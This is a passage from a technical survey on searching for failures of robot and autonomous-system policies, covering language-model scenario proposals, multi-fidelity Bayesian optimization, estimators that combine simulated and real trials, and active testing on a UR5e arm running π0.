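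**Proposals.** LLAMBO gives the language model a target score and asks for settings that would reach it. In a failure search, the target would be a negative margin. Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, propose three ways to combine such suggestions with the GP's own choice. The first picks between the two at random and favours the GP more and more as the search goes on. The second accepts the language model's scenario *x*_LM only if its acquisition score is close enough to the best one. For a search that minimizes the margin, the condition is

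$$\mathrm{LCB}(x_{\mathrm{LM}}) < \min_x \mathrm{LCB}(x)+\psi$$

where LCB is the lower confidence bound and ψ is a tolerance. In the three-candidate example from the theory section, the bounds were −0.08 for A, −0.40 for B and −0.10 for C. If the language model proposes C, a tolerance of 0.1 rejects it and the search runs B, while a tolerance of 0.35 accepts it. The third method draws possible results for the proposed scenario from the GP, keeps those that would beat the best current prediction, and refits the GP with them before choosing.

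Chang's group proved that even with useless suggestions, regret grows at the same rate as with GP-UCB, up to logarithmic factors for the third method. For this to hold, the first two methods must reduce the language model's influence fast enough. For example, the first could use the language model's suggestion on rollout *t* with probability 1/√*t*, or about 27 times in 200 rollouts. The result limits the harm from bad suggestions without guaranteeing any gain, and it assumes that the margin fits the GP's kernel.

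**Surrogate.** LLAMBO can also write each past result as a sentence and prompt the language model to predict the score of an untried point. For a robot, a result might read "friction is 0.41, vase distance is 3 cm, margin is 2 cm". Repeating the prompt gives a mean and a standard deviation for the predicted score. This is the weakest of the four uses. In the tests by Rychert and colleagues, a random forest made the most accurate predictions and a GP had the best-calibrated uncertainty, while the language model's error ranges were too narrow. Two smaller language models gave unstable or invalid predictions. Error ranges that are too narrow would make a failure search abandon unexplored regions too early.

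### One loop for a pick-and-place policy

Suppose the robot has to pick up a cup and place it beside a glass vase. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for failures on similar tasks without a language model. They varied 25 numbers: the objects' positions, the camera's position and angle, the position of the light, and the colours of the table and of reflections. With a language model added, a search could run as follows:

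1. The tester sends the language model the task, the definition of the margin, and the name, unit and range of each parameter. It returns ten scenes as JSON, a text format for named values, each with a one-sentence reason, such as "the low light behind the vase may hide its rim".
2. A checking program rejects scenes with missing values and repairs those that contradict the instruction. If the instruction mentions a bowl next to a plate, for example, the method of Zhao and colleagues moves the two objects as little as possible until they are close together again.
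3. The simulator runs the scenes and returns ten margins. The GP fits the repaired numbers and ignores the written reasons.
4. The language model receives the scenes and margins, along with the moment when each margin was lowest, such as "gripper 0.4 cm from the vase at 6.2 seconds". It writes 20 new scenes.
5. The GP scores these scenes together with 1,000 random ones, and the simulator runs the scene with the best score. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

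The random candidates let the search reach scenes that the language model doesn't write. If the language model suggests a new factor, such as whether the cup is wet, the tester has to add it to the simulator and the GP and mark all earlier rollouts as dry. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) goes further and lets a language-model agent change the bounds, constraints and acquisition rule during the search, while a separate program does the numerical work.

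A language model can also supply scenarios as code. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes ChatScene, which uses a language model to describe a dangerous driving situation, extracts the road users and their behaviour from the description, and produces a script in the scenario language Scenic. A script can add objects that a fixed list of parameters leaves out. However, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two scripts, so a GP would need numbers extracted from each one.

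### Gains on control systems

The tool in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* has no separate surrogate. GPT-5 mini reads the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten latest simulations, and then writes one new input. It ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements from the ARCH-COMP competition, although it had only 100 simulations per search and the other tools had 1,500. The table gives successful searches out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. FReaK, the surrogate-based tool from the benchmark section, did best of the competition's tools on all five:

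| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (1) |
| Speed stays below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed | 10 (251) | 10 (6) | 10 (5) |
| All four gaps between cars stay above 7.5 | 7 (338) | 10 (111) | 10 (9) |
| Last two cars regularly keep a gap of 8 | 0 | 10 (177) | 5 (59) |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 3 (932) | 10 (2) | 0 |

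FReaK needed only about two simulations for the requirement in the last row, so the smaller budget doesn't explain the zero there. The paper attributes it to the gear signal, which takes only a few separate values and so keeps the margin at fixed levels. The language model also did worse than random sampling on one requirement for the magnet controller. Random sampling succeeded in every search, with an average of 39 simulations, while GPT-5 mini succeeded in one search out of ten, after 97 simulations.

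A second experiment, with the smaller GPT-5 nano, tested how much it helps to describe the problem in the prompt. When the prompt left out the requirement and the variable names, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit of 120 and failed in one search. When the prompt included them, it needed 1.4 on average and always succeeded, since full throttle and no braking is the obvious thing to try. But on another requirement for the line of cars, including this information reduced the number of successful searches from ten out of ten to five and raised the average from 12 to 59 simulations.

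On a different magnet requirement, GPT-5 nano found a failure in its first simulation every time, while random sampling never found one. It did so even without variable names, so the meaning of the variables can't explain the result. The model may tend to produce constant or round values, which uniform sampling almost never draws. A few constant and extreme inputs would therefore be a fairer baseline than random sampling.

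The experiments cost about $100 in total, but each simulation took 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini and 11 seconds with GPT-5 nano, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. If a robot rollout takes 60 seconds, an extra 82 seconds is worthwhile only if the model's scenes cause failures more than 2.4 times as often as random ones. With rollouts of 1.6 seconds, they would have to cause failures more than 52 times as often. Asking for ten scenes per call reduces the wait per scene.

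### Gains in driving tests

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*, tested Baidu's driving system Apollo with an evolutionary search. GPT-4 wrote the first scenarios and proposed new ones whenever the search stalled. They then removed each use of GPT-4 separately. The figures are averages over five runs of 24 hours:

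| Version | Scenarios run | Failures | Types of failure | Time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3,756 | 313 | 10 | 11 min |
| Random first scenarios | 3,922 | 308 | 10 | 39 min |
| No proposals during the search | 3,352 | 138 | 6 | 17 min |

The first scenarios saved about half an hour but made almost no difference to the total number of failures found over a day. Half an hour could still matter on a physical robot, where testing may be limited to a few hours. The later proposals more than doubled the number of failures and revealed four more types, which Tian and colleagues distinguished by root cause. But the version without these proposals got no new scenarios in their place, and random ones added at the same moments might also have helped the search out of its dead ends.

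In Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim's *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), GPT-5 nano writes driving scenarios and GPT-5 mini gives it advice when progress stalls. Each scenario specifies the speeds and relative positions of two cars in six ten-second segments. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a genetic algorithm on the same grid of positions and 64% for ChatScene, which received no feedback from the simulations. The genetic algorithm still found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 compared with 136 for Teach-to-Crash. The advice did not raise the collision rate. In one of the two test set-ups, 90.8% of scenarios written with advice ended in a collision, compared with 92.6% without it.

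Only nine of 9,000 planned scenarios failed the validity check. The format allows few kinds of error, and the checking program moved out-of-range values to the nearest limit instead of rejecting them. A language model that places objects freely on a cluttered table would probably produce more invalid scenes.

Neither driving study compared its method with random sampling or with a surrogate alone. For robot arms, no experiment seems to isolate the language model's contribution. Zhao's group compared their search with random scenes and with an evolutionary strategy, but none of the three methods used a language model.

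### Where proposals go wrong

A language model tends to suggest hazards that people often write about. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), two evaluators judged all 25 generated drone scenarios relevant and useful, but many were too similar. *Teach-to-Crash* reports about 404 clusters of failures per run, from about 408 collisions. The clustering merged almost nothing, so it can't show how many different failures there were. Tian's group measures how far new scenarios are from the examples in the prompt and asks the model again if the distance is too small.

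Language models are also weak at choosing precise numbers. If a policy drops the cup only when friction is between 0.37 and 0.40, a language model that proposes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 will miss the failure, even if it correctly describes the danger of a slippery cup. Their advantage over random starts also seems to shrink when a problem has more parameters. In the software-tuning tests of *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025), searches that started from a language model's examples reached the top rank on all problems with few parameters, compared with 27% for random starts. With a medium number of parameters, the figures were 50% and 21%. Stronger models may do better. On the requirement for all four gaps between cars, GPT-5 nano succeeded in one search, while GPT-5 mini, with more reasoning effort, succeeded in all ten.

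A vision-language-action model may also share blind spots with the language model that tests it, because both learned from internet data. If that data rarely shows a transparent lid on a shiny table, the robot may fail there and the language model may never suggest the scene. None of these experiments measured whether this happens. A tester could check for failures that turn up only among the random candidates.

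### Separating knowledge from extra tries

A language model's apparent head start can come from the experimental set-up. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) examined a tuning system that scored 88.7% on its first evaluation, compared with 83.7% for random search. But the system's first evaluation used a fixed default, before it called the language model. When random search started from the same default, the language model led by only 0.2 percentage points after two evaluations and trailed by 0.37 after twelve. On one dataset, the language model stayed close to the default and reached 73% accuracy, while random search reached 82%.

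Extra candidates can also make a language model look better at finding failures than it is. Suppose 10% of random scenes cause a failure, and a surrogate can rank scenes perfectly. If the surrogate picks the best of 20 random scenes for each rollout, 88% of rollouts will find a failure, because that is how often at least one of the 20 scenes causes one. A language model that writes 20 candidates per rollout for this surrogate could therefore appear almost nine times as good as random sampling, even if its scenes are no more likely to cause failures than random ones.

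A fair experiment would give every version the same GP, acquisition function, number of rollouts and number of candidates per rollout, counting any that the checking program rejects. It would compare these sources of scenes:

- random scenes;
- the language model with the full task description;
- the same language model with every name replaced by "parameter 1", "parameter 2" and so on;
- the language model's scenes with each parameter's values shuffled among them;
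- an engineer's short list of default and extreme scenes, followed by random ones.

The experiment should compare the number of distinct failures that recur when the tester reruns them. If the full description leads to more of these failures than the nameless version, the meaning of the words helps. If the shuffled scenes do as well as the originals, the language model contributes useful individual values but no useful combinations. If the engineer's list does as well, the tester doesn't need a language model. The experiment also needs several policies and tasks, because repeated calls with the same prompt can return similar scenes, and ten searches on one policy could all depend on the same lucky suggestion.

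## Combining cheap simulators, detailed simulators and real trials

Most of the searches described so far run every scenario in the same simulator or on the same robot. Testers can often choose between a coarse simulator that might take one second per rollout, a detailed one that might take five, and the real robot, which might take a minute or more. These sources differ in fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the real robot and its surroundings. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization (BO) fits one surrogate to the results from all of them, and chooses both the next scenario and where to run it.

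### A Gaussian process for two simulators

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, model the accurate margin as a constant times the cheap margin, plus a gap:

$$f_2(x)=\eta f_1(x)+g(x)$$

Here *f*₁ is the margin in the cheap simulator, *f*₂ is the margin in the accurate one, and η is a constant estimated from the data. The gap *g* has its own Gaussian process (GP), independent of *f*₁. If the cheap simulator always overstates the margin by 1 cm, *g* is −1 cm everywhere, and a few accurate runs are enough to learn it. Learning a gap that changes from scenario to scenario takes many more accurate runs.

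The model lets a cheap run change the prediction for the accurate simulator, both in the same scenario and in nearby ones. How much it changes depends on the correlation between the two margins:

$$\rho=\frac{\eta s_1}{\sqrt{\eta^2s_1^2+s_g^2}}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*_*g* are the prior standard deviations of the cheap margin and the gap. A noiseless cheap run removes a share ρ² of the variance of the accurate margin in that scenario. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 81%, and at 0.3 it is 9%.

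Suppose the cheap and accurate margins each have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 cm, and a run of the cheap simulator gives −1 cm. If their correlation is 0.9, the predicted accurate margin is −0.9 cm with a standard deviation of 0.87 cm, so the chance of failure rises from 50% to 85%. If the correlation is 0.3, the prediction is −0.3 cm with a standard deviation of 1.91 cm, and the chance of failure rises only to 56%.

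### Information per unit of cost

The search picks the scenario *x* and simulator *i* with the most expected information per unit of cost:

$$(x,i)_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{x,\,i}\frac{\mathrm{ES}_i(x)}{c_i}$$

The cost of one run is *c*ᵢ, and ES is the entropy search score from the theory section, here for the worst scenario in the accurate simulator. A simpler version of the rule, which counts only the variance removed in the scenario itself, is easy to work out by hand. Let a cheap run cost 1 and an accurate run cost 5:

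| Correlation | Cheap run, variance removed per unit of cost | Accurate run, variance removed per unit of cost | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 20% | Cheap |
| 0.3 | 9% | 20% | Accurate |

The cheap run is better whenever ρ² exceeds the ratio of its cost to the accurate run's cost, which here requires a correlation above 0.45. At a correlation of 0.9, one cheap run leaves only 19% of the variance in that scenario. An accurate run there would then remove less than 4% of the original variance per unit of cost, so the rule selects a new scenario instead. A failure search therefore needs a separate criterion for confirming suspected failures, because a failure in the cheap simulator alone doesn't count.

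Screening scenarios in the cheap simulator helps only if its results correlate well enough with the accurate simulator's. Suppose again that a cheap run takes 1 unit and an accurate run takes 5. Suppose also that 10% of scenarios fail in each simulator and the margins are normally distributed. Random accurate runs then take 50 units per failure. If the tester instead runs random scenarios in the cheap simulator and reruns only the failures in the accurate one, each rerun takes 15 units in total, 10 for the cheap runs that lead to it and 5 for the rerun itself. At a correlation of 0.9 between the two simulators' margins, about 69% of the reruns fail, so each confirmed failure takes about 22 units. At 0.3, only about 22% fail, and each confirmed failure takes about 69 units, more than with random accurate runs.

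### A forerunner on a real pendulum

Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, used this kind of model to tune a controller that balances a pole on a cart, rather than to find failures. Their model is the formula above with η = 1. They divided information by time, counting 1 second for a simulation and 30 seconds for a physical experiment.

The prior settings imply a correlation of only 0.2 between simulation and reality. By the simple rule, a simulation removes 4% of the variance per second and an experiment 3.3%, so even this weak simulator is slightly more efficient at first. Over ten runs, the method needed an average of 2.7 physical experiments and 11.9 simulations, or about 93 seconds, compared with 3.5 experiments, or 105 seconds, for the version without a simulator. The larger gain was in quality, since the version without a simulator failed to find a stable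 controller in four of its ten runs.

### Falsification on small control tasks

Shahrooei's group adopted the approach for falsification. They tested trained controllers on three small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. They compared multi-fidelity BO with plain BO on the accurate simulator and with random search, using 15 random seeds and 25 to 35 runs per search. They made the low-fidelity simulator from the accurate one, by adding noise to its state in one set-up and rounding some values to two decimal places in the other.

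On the cart-pole task, the number of expensive runs fell by up to 20% on average with the noisy simulator and 10% with the rounded one. The reductions were 24% and 12% for the car, and 23% and 20% for the lander. A separate set of ten searches per task gave these average lowest margins:

| Task | Multi-fidelity, noise | Multi-fidelity, rounding | Plain BO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −0.102 | −0.102 | −0.099 | −0.098 |
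| Hill climbing | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.042 |
| Lunar lander | −0.362 | −0.492 | −0.551 | −0.291 |

On the cart-pole task, the methods hardly differed, and random search did almost as well as the rest. On the lander task, plain Bayesian optimization found the worst failures.

The savings are also smaller than they look. If a search replaces 20% of its runs with ones that take a fifth as long, its total running time falls by 16%, and replacing 10% saves 8%. The 5-to-1 ratio was also an assumption, since adding noise or rounding numbers doesn't make a simulator run faster. Above all, a simulator with noise or rounding added still has the right physics. A simulator built to run faster may get friction or contact wrong in the same direction every time, which is much harder to correct than noise or rounding.

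The same researchers addressed some of these problems two years later. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, built cheap simulators that differ more from the accurate one. The cheap cart-pole, for example, pushes the cart with half the force and uses a cruder method to compute its motion. They measured the cost ratios and reran the failures from cheaper simulators in the accurate one, counting only those that failed again. Each search had 200 runs. The savings below are relative to plain BO on the accurate simulator, and the two figures come from versions with two and three simulators:

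| Task | Cost of an accurate run (cheap run = 1) | Share of accurate runs, two simulators | Saving per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 20.8 | 23% | 32% and 50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 27% | 65% and 69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 11% | 26% and 18% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 8% | 3% and 58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% | 70% and 61% |

With the same number of runs, plain BO found more confirmed failures than multi-fidelity BO on every task except the lander. Multi-fidelity BO's advantage therefore comes entirely from its lower cost per run, so it depends on the cost ratios being right. Shahrooei and colleagues computed each ratio from both the difference in running time and the similarity of the trajectories. The roundabout ratio is puzzling, because the low-fidelity version differs only in how cautiously the other cars drive. TuRBO, which searches one small box at a time and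 used only the accurate simulator, found the most confirmed failures on three of the five tasks. The experiment had no random baseline.

### Finding failures among 44,911 driving segments

Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS) aims to find failures and estimate how often they occur in use. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues developed it at the self-driving company Waymo and described it in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024). They tested a driving planner on 44,911 recorded traffic segments, each with 32 simulated rollouts. They based the margin on the shortest time to collision in each rollout and set the threshold so that 1% of segments, about 449, counted as failures.

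An accurate evaluation used all 32 rollouts and cost 1. A cheap one used five of them and cost 5/32, or 0.16. The search worked in three steps:

1. Spend 20 units on random segments and fit a GP to the results, with each segment described by 12 numbers.
2. Spend two batches of 15 units on the evaluations that should most reduce the average of *p*(1 − *p*) per unit of cost, where *p* is a segment's predicted chance of failure.
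3. Use the predicted chances to draw about 2,245 segments for accurate evaluation, and weight the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

Sinha and colleagues also tested versions without the cheap level, without guided selection or without a GP, which shows how much each part contributes:

| Surrogate | Selection in step 2 | Levels | Share of all failures found | Relative error of the failure rate |
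|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Accurate only | 5% | 37% |
| GP | Random | Accurate only | 37% | 24% |
| GP | Random | Both | 46% | 12% |
| GP | Guided | Accurate only | 39% | 10% |
| GP (full BAMS) | Guided | Both | 51% | 9% |

Most of the gain in failures came from using a GP. Adding low-fidelity evaluations then helped more than guided selection did. With random selection, they raised the share from 37% to 46%, while guided selection without them reached 39%. For the failure rate, guided selection mattered more than low-fidelity evaluations.

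The paper reports a variance about 15 times lower than with random sampling. That baseline seems unusually weak, since it gave the segments random scores and sampled in proportion to them. Drawing 2,245 segments with equal probability would give a relative error of about 21%. Compared with that fairer baseline, the paper's variance is about five times lower.

As with noise and rounding, the five-rollout level here is an easier case than a separate simulator would be. Its rollouts come from the same simulator as the other 27, so it has sampling error but no difference in physics. Sinha and colleagues add that the method needs a numerical margin, so it can't use tests that return only pass or fail.

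### Searching for the gap itself

A simulator can also be wrong about whether a robot fails at all. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, ran two searches with BO on a four-legged robot. The first looked for the lowest margin in simulation. The second ran the same test in simulation and on the robot, and looked for the largest difference between the two margins. If the lowest simulated margin is *m* and the largest difference is *e*, the real margin can't be below *m* − *e* in any scenario:

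$$\min_x f_{\text{real}}(x)\ \ge\ m-e$$

The test varied only the commanded walking speed, and the margin measured how closely the robot kept to it. In simulation the lowest margin was about 0.014, so the robot passed at every speed. The largest difference between simulation and the real robot was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp. The lower bound on the real margin in the laboratory was therefore 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091, so a failure was possible but not certain. The real robot failed at its highest forward speed, with a margin of −0.045. Akella and colleagues think the battery was losing voltage. On grass, sand and the ramp, the robot failed because it slipped.

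The bound holds with high probability under the usual assumptions about the kernel and how strongly the margins vary. It can be very conservative, because the lowest simulated margin and the largest difference may occur in different scenarios. The second search also looks for the largest difference in either direction, so it may end in a scenario where the real robot does better than the simulator.

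### False failures and missed failures

A false failure is one that occurs in the cheap simulator but not in the accurate one. It wastes an accurate run or a real trial, though the result still gives the surrogate data about the gap. In *PrimeSim* (2026), learned world models stand in for an ordinary simulator, and one of them underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The best policy failed from 15% of its starting positions in the ordinary simulator but from 33% of the same positions in the world model, so at least 55% of the world model's failures for this policy were false. The paper's own world model stayed within 7 points of the ordinary simulator's success rate for all eight policies, but even identical success rates can hide false and missed failures that cancel out.

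Missed failures are harder to correct. When a scenario passes in the cheap simulator, its predicted chance of failure falls, so the search has less reason to run it in the detailed one and may never get a result that contradicts the prediction. In the screening example above, the tester would miss 31% of the real failures at a correlation of 0.9 and 78% at 0.3. A tester who had trusted the quadruped's simulator would have had no failure to check. World models have a similar weakness, since they usually understate how sharply a policy's success changes between similar scenes. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model that best tracked overall success rates still poorly captured differences in the stage at which policies fail.

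The cheap simulator can miss failures near the failure boundary even when its results correlate highly with the detailed simulator's. Suppose the cup from the contact section falls whenever friction is below 0.40, but the cheap simulator puts the limit at 0.35. If friction varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the simulators agree in 94% of scenarios and their pass-or-fail results have a correlation of 0.87. Every disagreement is a missed failure just below the 0.40 limit. The two-level GP models these disagreements poorly because it uses one constant η everywhere and assumes that the gap between the simulators changes smoothly.

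The correlation also depends on the policy. One model Kim tested succeeded in nearly every test in one simulator and failed every test in another, so neither simulator's results could help predict which scenarios it would fail in the other.

The tester can catch missed failures by setting aside some accurate runs for a random sample of the scenarios that passed in the cheap simulator. If 5% of those scenarios really fail, 40 such runs have an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. If all 40 pass, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 7.5% of the scenarios that passed in the cheap simulator really fail, and this bound doesn't depend on the surrogate's predictions.

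### Estimates that mix simulated and real trials

Recent work on robot policies combines simulated and real results for a different purpose, which is to estimate a policy's average performance with a statistical guarantee. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run *n* randomly chosen scenarios both on the robot and in simulation, and *N* more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

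$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i)$$

where *y* is a real score and *s* a simulated one. The first term is the average over the extra simulations, and the second corrects its bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 76% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 60 paired scenarios it succeeds 70% of the time on the robot and 80% in simulation. The estimate is then 76 + (70 − 80) = 66%. The correction is right on average however biased the simulator is, but a poor simulator makes it noisy.

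Mixing helps only if the differences *y* − *s* vary less than the real scores do, a rule that the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this limit by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

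$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right)$$

With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.9 again removes 81% of the variance and 0.3 removes 9%. A hundred real trials would then be worth about 526 in the first case and 110 in the second. The results on real systems follow the same pattern:

| Test | Correlation | Gain from adding simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, distance to other cars at intersections | above 0.9 | 83% less variance |
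| Badithela and colleagues, arm with a diffusion policy | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues, π0 with four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% fewer real trials |
| Luo and colleagues, walking robot | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
| Badithela and colleagues, π0 with three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The two π0 rows use the same policy, robot and simulator, but one leaves out the hardest starting position, which removes most of the variation that the simulator could predict. A tester therefore has to measure the correlation on the scenarios of interest, because a figure from an easier or harder set may not apply. For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict the real score from the simulated score and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training the model used up 50 of the 200 paired trials, so the variance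 fell by only 6%.

More simulations can't replace real trials beyond a certain point. Badithela and colleagues added up to 50,000 simulations to 60 paired trials of π0, but their interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. To make the pairs match better, they used the same random seed on the robot and in simulation, and averaged simulations from 20 slightly different object positions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a similar estimator and reconstructs the real scenes from images with 3D Gaussian splatting.

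Badithela and colleagues give a stronger guarantee than Luo and colleagues. Their intervals contain the true average with at least the stated probability for any number of trials, provided the scenarios are random. Luo and colleagues' intervals rely on an estimated variance. In a test between two simulators, Badithela's group found that intervals of this kind could contain the true value less often as simulations were added. Neither method's guarantee holds if the tester keeps checking the interval and stops when it looks good. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated and real results into intervals that remain valid no matter when testing stops. It uses the same betting idea as Li and colleagues' bound on new kinds of failure.

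A saving of 20% to 25% is useful in a hardware-only study with a budget of 100 trials, such as that of Liao and colleagues, but better scoring may save more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a method for comparing policies that needs about 45% fewer real trials when it scores partial progress instead of only success or failure.

None of these estimators searches for failures. Luo and colleagues warn that an average can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Their theory also assumes randomly drawn scenarios, which a guided search doesn't provide. Badithela and colleagues suggest running more real trials where simulation and reality differ most. This would make their method more like the quadruped search, but the estimate would then need importance-sampling weights.

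## Experiments on physical robots

Choosing scenarios well should help most on hardware, where every rollout takes an operator's time as well as the robot's. The benefit is hard to measure there because testers rarely learn how the untested scenarios would have turned out. Liao and colleagues solved this by first running every valid scenario, then comparing the search methods on the recorded results.

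### All 2,331 scenarios on one arm

They fine-tuned π0 separately for the block, cup and pot tasks described earlier, with 120 to 160 human demonstrations each. A UR5e arm carried out the tasks, with one camera on its wrist and another overlooking the scene. In the pot task, the arm first had to take off the lid. The arm's limited reach cut the 1,089 combinations of position, height and camera view to 804 each for the block and cup tasks. The pot task had 723 because overlapping objects also ruled out some combinations. Each rollout took about a minute including the reset, and all the rollouts together took roughly 39 hours.

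The demonstrations covered two opposite quarters of the table, table heights of 1 and 3 inches, and camera views from the back and the right. The tests added the other two quarters, a height of 2 inches, and a view from the back right.

Liao's group then replayed both kinds of testing on the recorded scores. Active testing started with 30 random scenarios, then used the surrogate to select each new scenario and updated the surrogate with its recorded score, until the total reached 100. Random testing drew all 100 scenarios at random and fitted a Gaussian process (GP) to the results. Each scenario has one recorded score, so the replay leaves out run-to-run variation, which Liao's group judged negligible after repeating some scenarios.

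### Rules for learning the whole map

The surrogates were a Gaussian process, a mixture density network and a deep ensemble of four small networks. One acquisition function picked the scenario with the largest standard deviation, and the other three measured information in different ways.

BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, looks for scenarios where different versions of the surrogate make different predictions:

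$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=H[y\mid x,D]-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H[y\mid x,\omega]$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in entropy search, and ω is one version of the surrogate, such as one network in the ensemble. The first term is the uncertainty after pooling the predictions of all versions, and the second is the average uncertainty within each version. If every network predicts a 50% chance of success, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. The uncertainty then comes from randomness in the outcome rather than differences between the networks, so another rollout would provide little information.

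Negative integrated posterior variance, or NIPV, uses the same idea as the method of Binois and colleagues. It favours the scenario *x* that would leave the least uncertainty, averaged over all *N* scenarios:

$$\mathrm{NIPV}(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\sigma^2_{+x}(x')$$

Here σ²₊ₓ(*x*′) is the variance that would remain at *x*′ after a rollout at *x*. An isolated corner of the table may have the largest standard deviation, but a rollout there reveals little about other positions, so a more central one may score better under NIPV. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) also takes other scenarios into account. It measures how much the result at *x* would reveal about the result in another scenario, averaged over randomly chosen scenarios.

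With an ordinary GP that has the same noise everywhere, BALD picks the scenario with the largest standard deviation. Liao's group also used a GP that keeps 128 sampled sets of kernel settings. With this GP, BALD can favour scenarios where different settings lead to different predictions.

### How many trials active testing saved

Random testing was a strong baseline, but most active methods matched or beat it. They typically reached random testing's lowest prediction error with 20 to 40 fewer trials and its best log-likelihood with 50 to 65 fewer. Log-likelihood depends on both the surrogate's predictions and the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates. The active methods' results also varied less between replays, which is useful to a tester who can run only one campaign. The deep ensemble with BALD did best overall.

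The larger saving probably depends on more than the choice of scenarios. If random testing reached its best log-likelihood at trial 100, the active methods matched it by trial 35 to 50. The first 30 trials were random, so the active methods had chosen only 5 to 20 scenarios by then. Random testing always used a GP, while some of the active methods used neural networks, which may have described the scores better. Fitting the same deep ensemble to random trials would separate the two effects. In one comparison that kept the GP fixed, BALD gave better log-likelihoods than the two variance rules, so the choice of scenarios did matter there.

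The resulting maps predicted performance accurately even for conditions missing from the demonstrations. Object position affected the score most, then camera view, then table height, but the sizes of the changes were very different, at about 6 inches between quarters of the table, 2.5 feet between camera positions and 1 inch between heights. The effects were roughly additive, so a new camera view and a new height together lowered the score by about the sum of their separate drops.

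### A map and a failure search need different trials

These results measure how accurately a surrogate predicts the score everywhere, not how many failures the tester finds. Suppose an ensemble of four networks gives these chances of success in three untested scenarios:

| Scenario | Four predictions | Average chance of failure | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
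| B | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 50% | 0.71 |
| C | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 95% | 0 |

BALD picks B because the result will show which two networks are wrong. A search for failures picks C because a failure there is almost certain. BALD would not pick C, since all four networks already make the same prediction for it.

After 100 trials, the tester can use a good map to look for failures by running the scenarios with the lowest predicted scores. But if testing stops at 100 trials, a search aimed at failures from the start would probably have found more of them. A researcher could compare the two approaches using the 2,331 recorded scores, without running more trials on the robot.

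A failure search could help only a little in some parts of their data, because random rollouts there already fail most of the time. In one quarter of the table, at the lowest height, the average score for setting the cup upright was about 0.5 out of 3. At most 17% of those rollouts could have been full successes, and only if all the others scored zero. At least 83% of random rollouts there would therefore fail, so a perfect search could find only about 1.2 times as many failures as random sampling.

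### Which failures are worth retraining on

Liao and colleagues also tested whether the map could show where new demonstrations would help most. One strategy collected demonstrations in scenarios where the policy had failed during active testing. The other chose the scenarios with the lowest predicted scores among those where the finished surrogate had low uncertainty, whether or not they had been run. Both strategies used the same number of scenarios. The researchers then retrained the policy and reran every scenario in a restricted part of the space, 108 for the cup and 218 for the pot.

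Observed failures were the better choice on both tasks. On the cup task, they raised the average score by 0.61 points, compared with 0.45 for predicted failures. The pot task has a maximum score of 6:

| Table height and camera | Average score before | Gain from observed failures | Gain from predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch, back | 3.43 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 3 inches, back | 4.06 | 1.48 | 0.78 |
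| 1 inch, right | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 3 inches, right | 3.83 | 1.85 | 0.84 |

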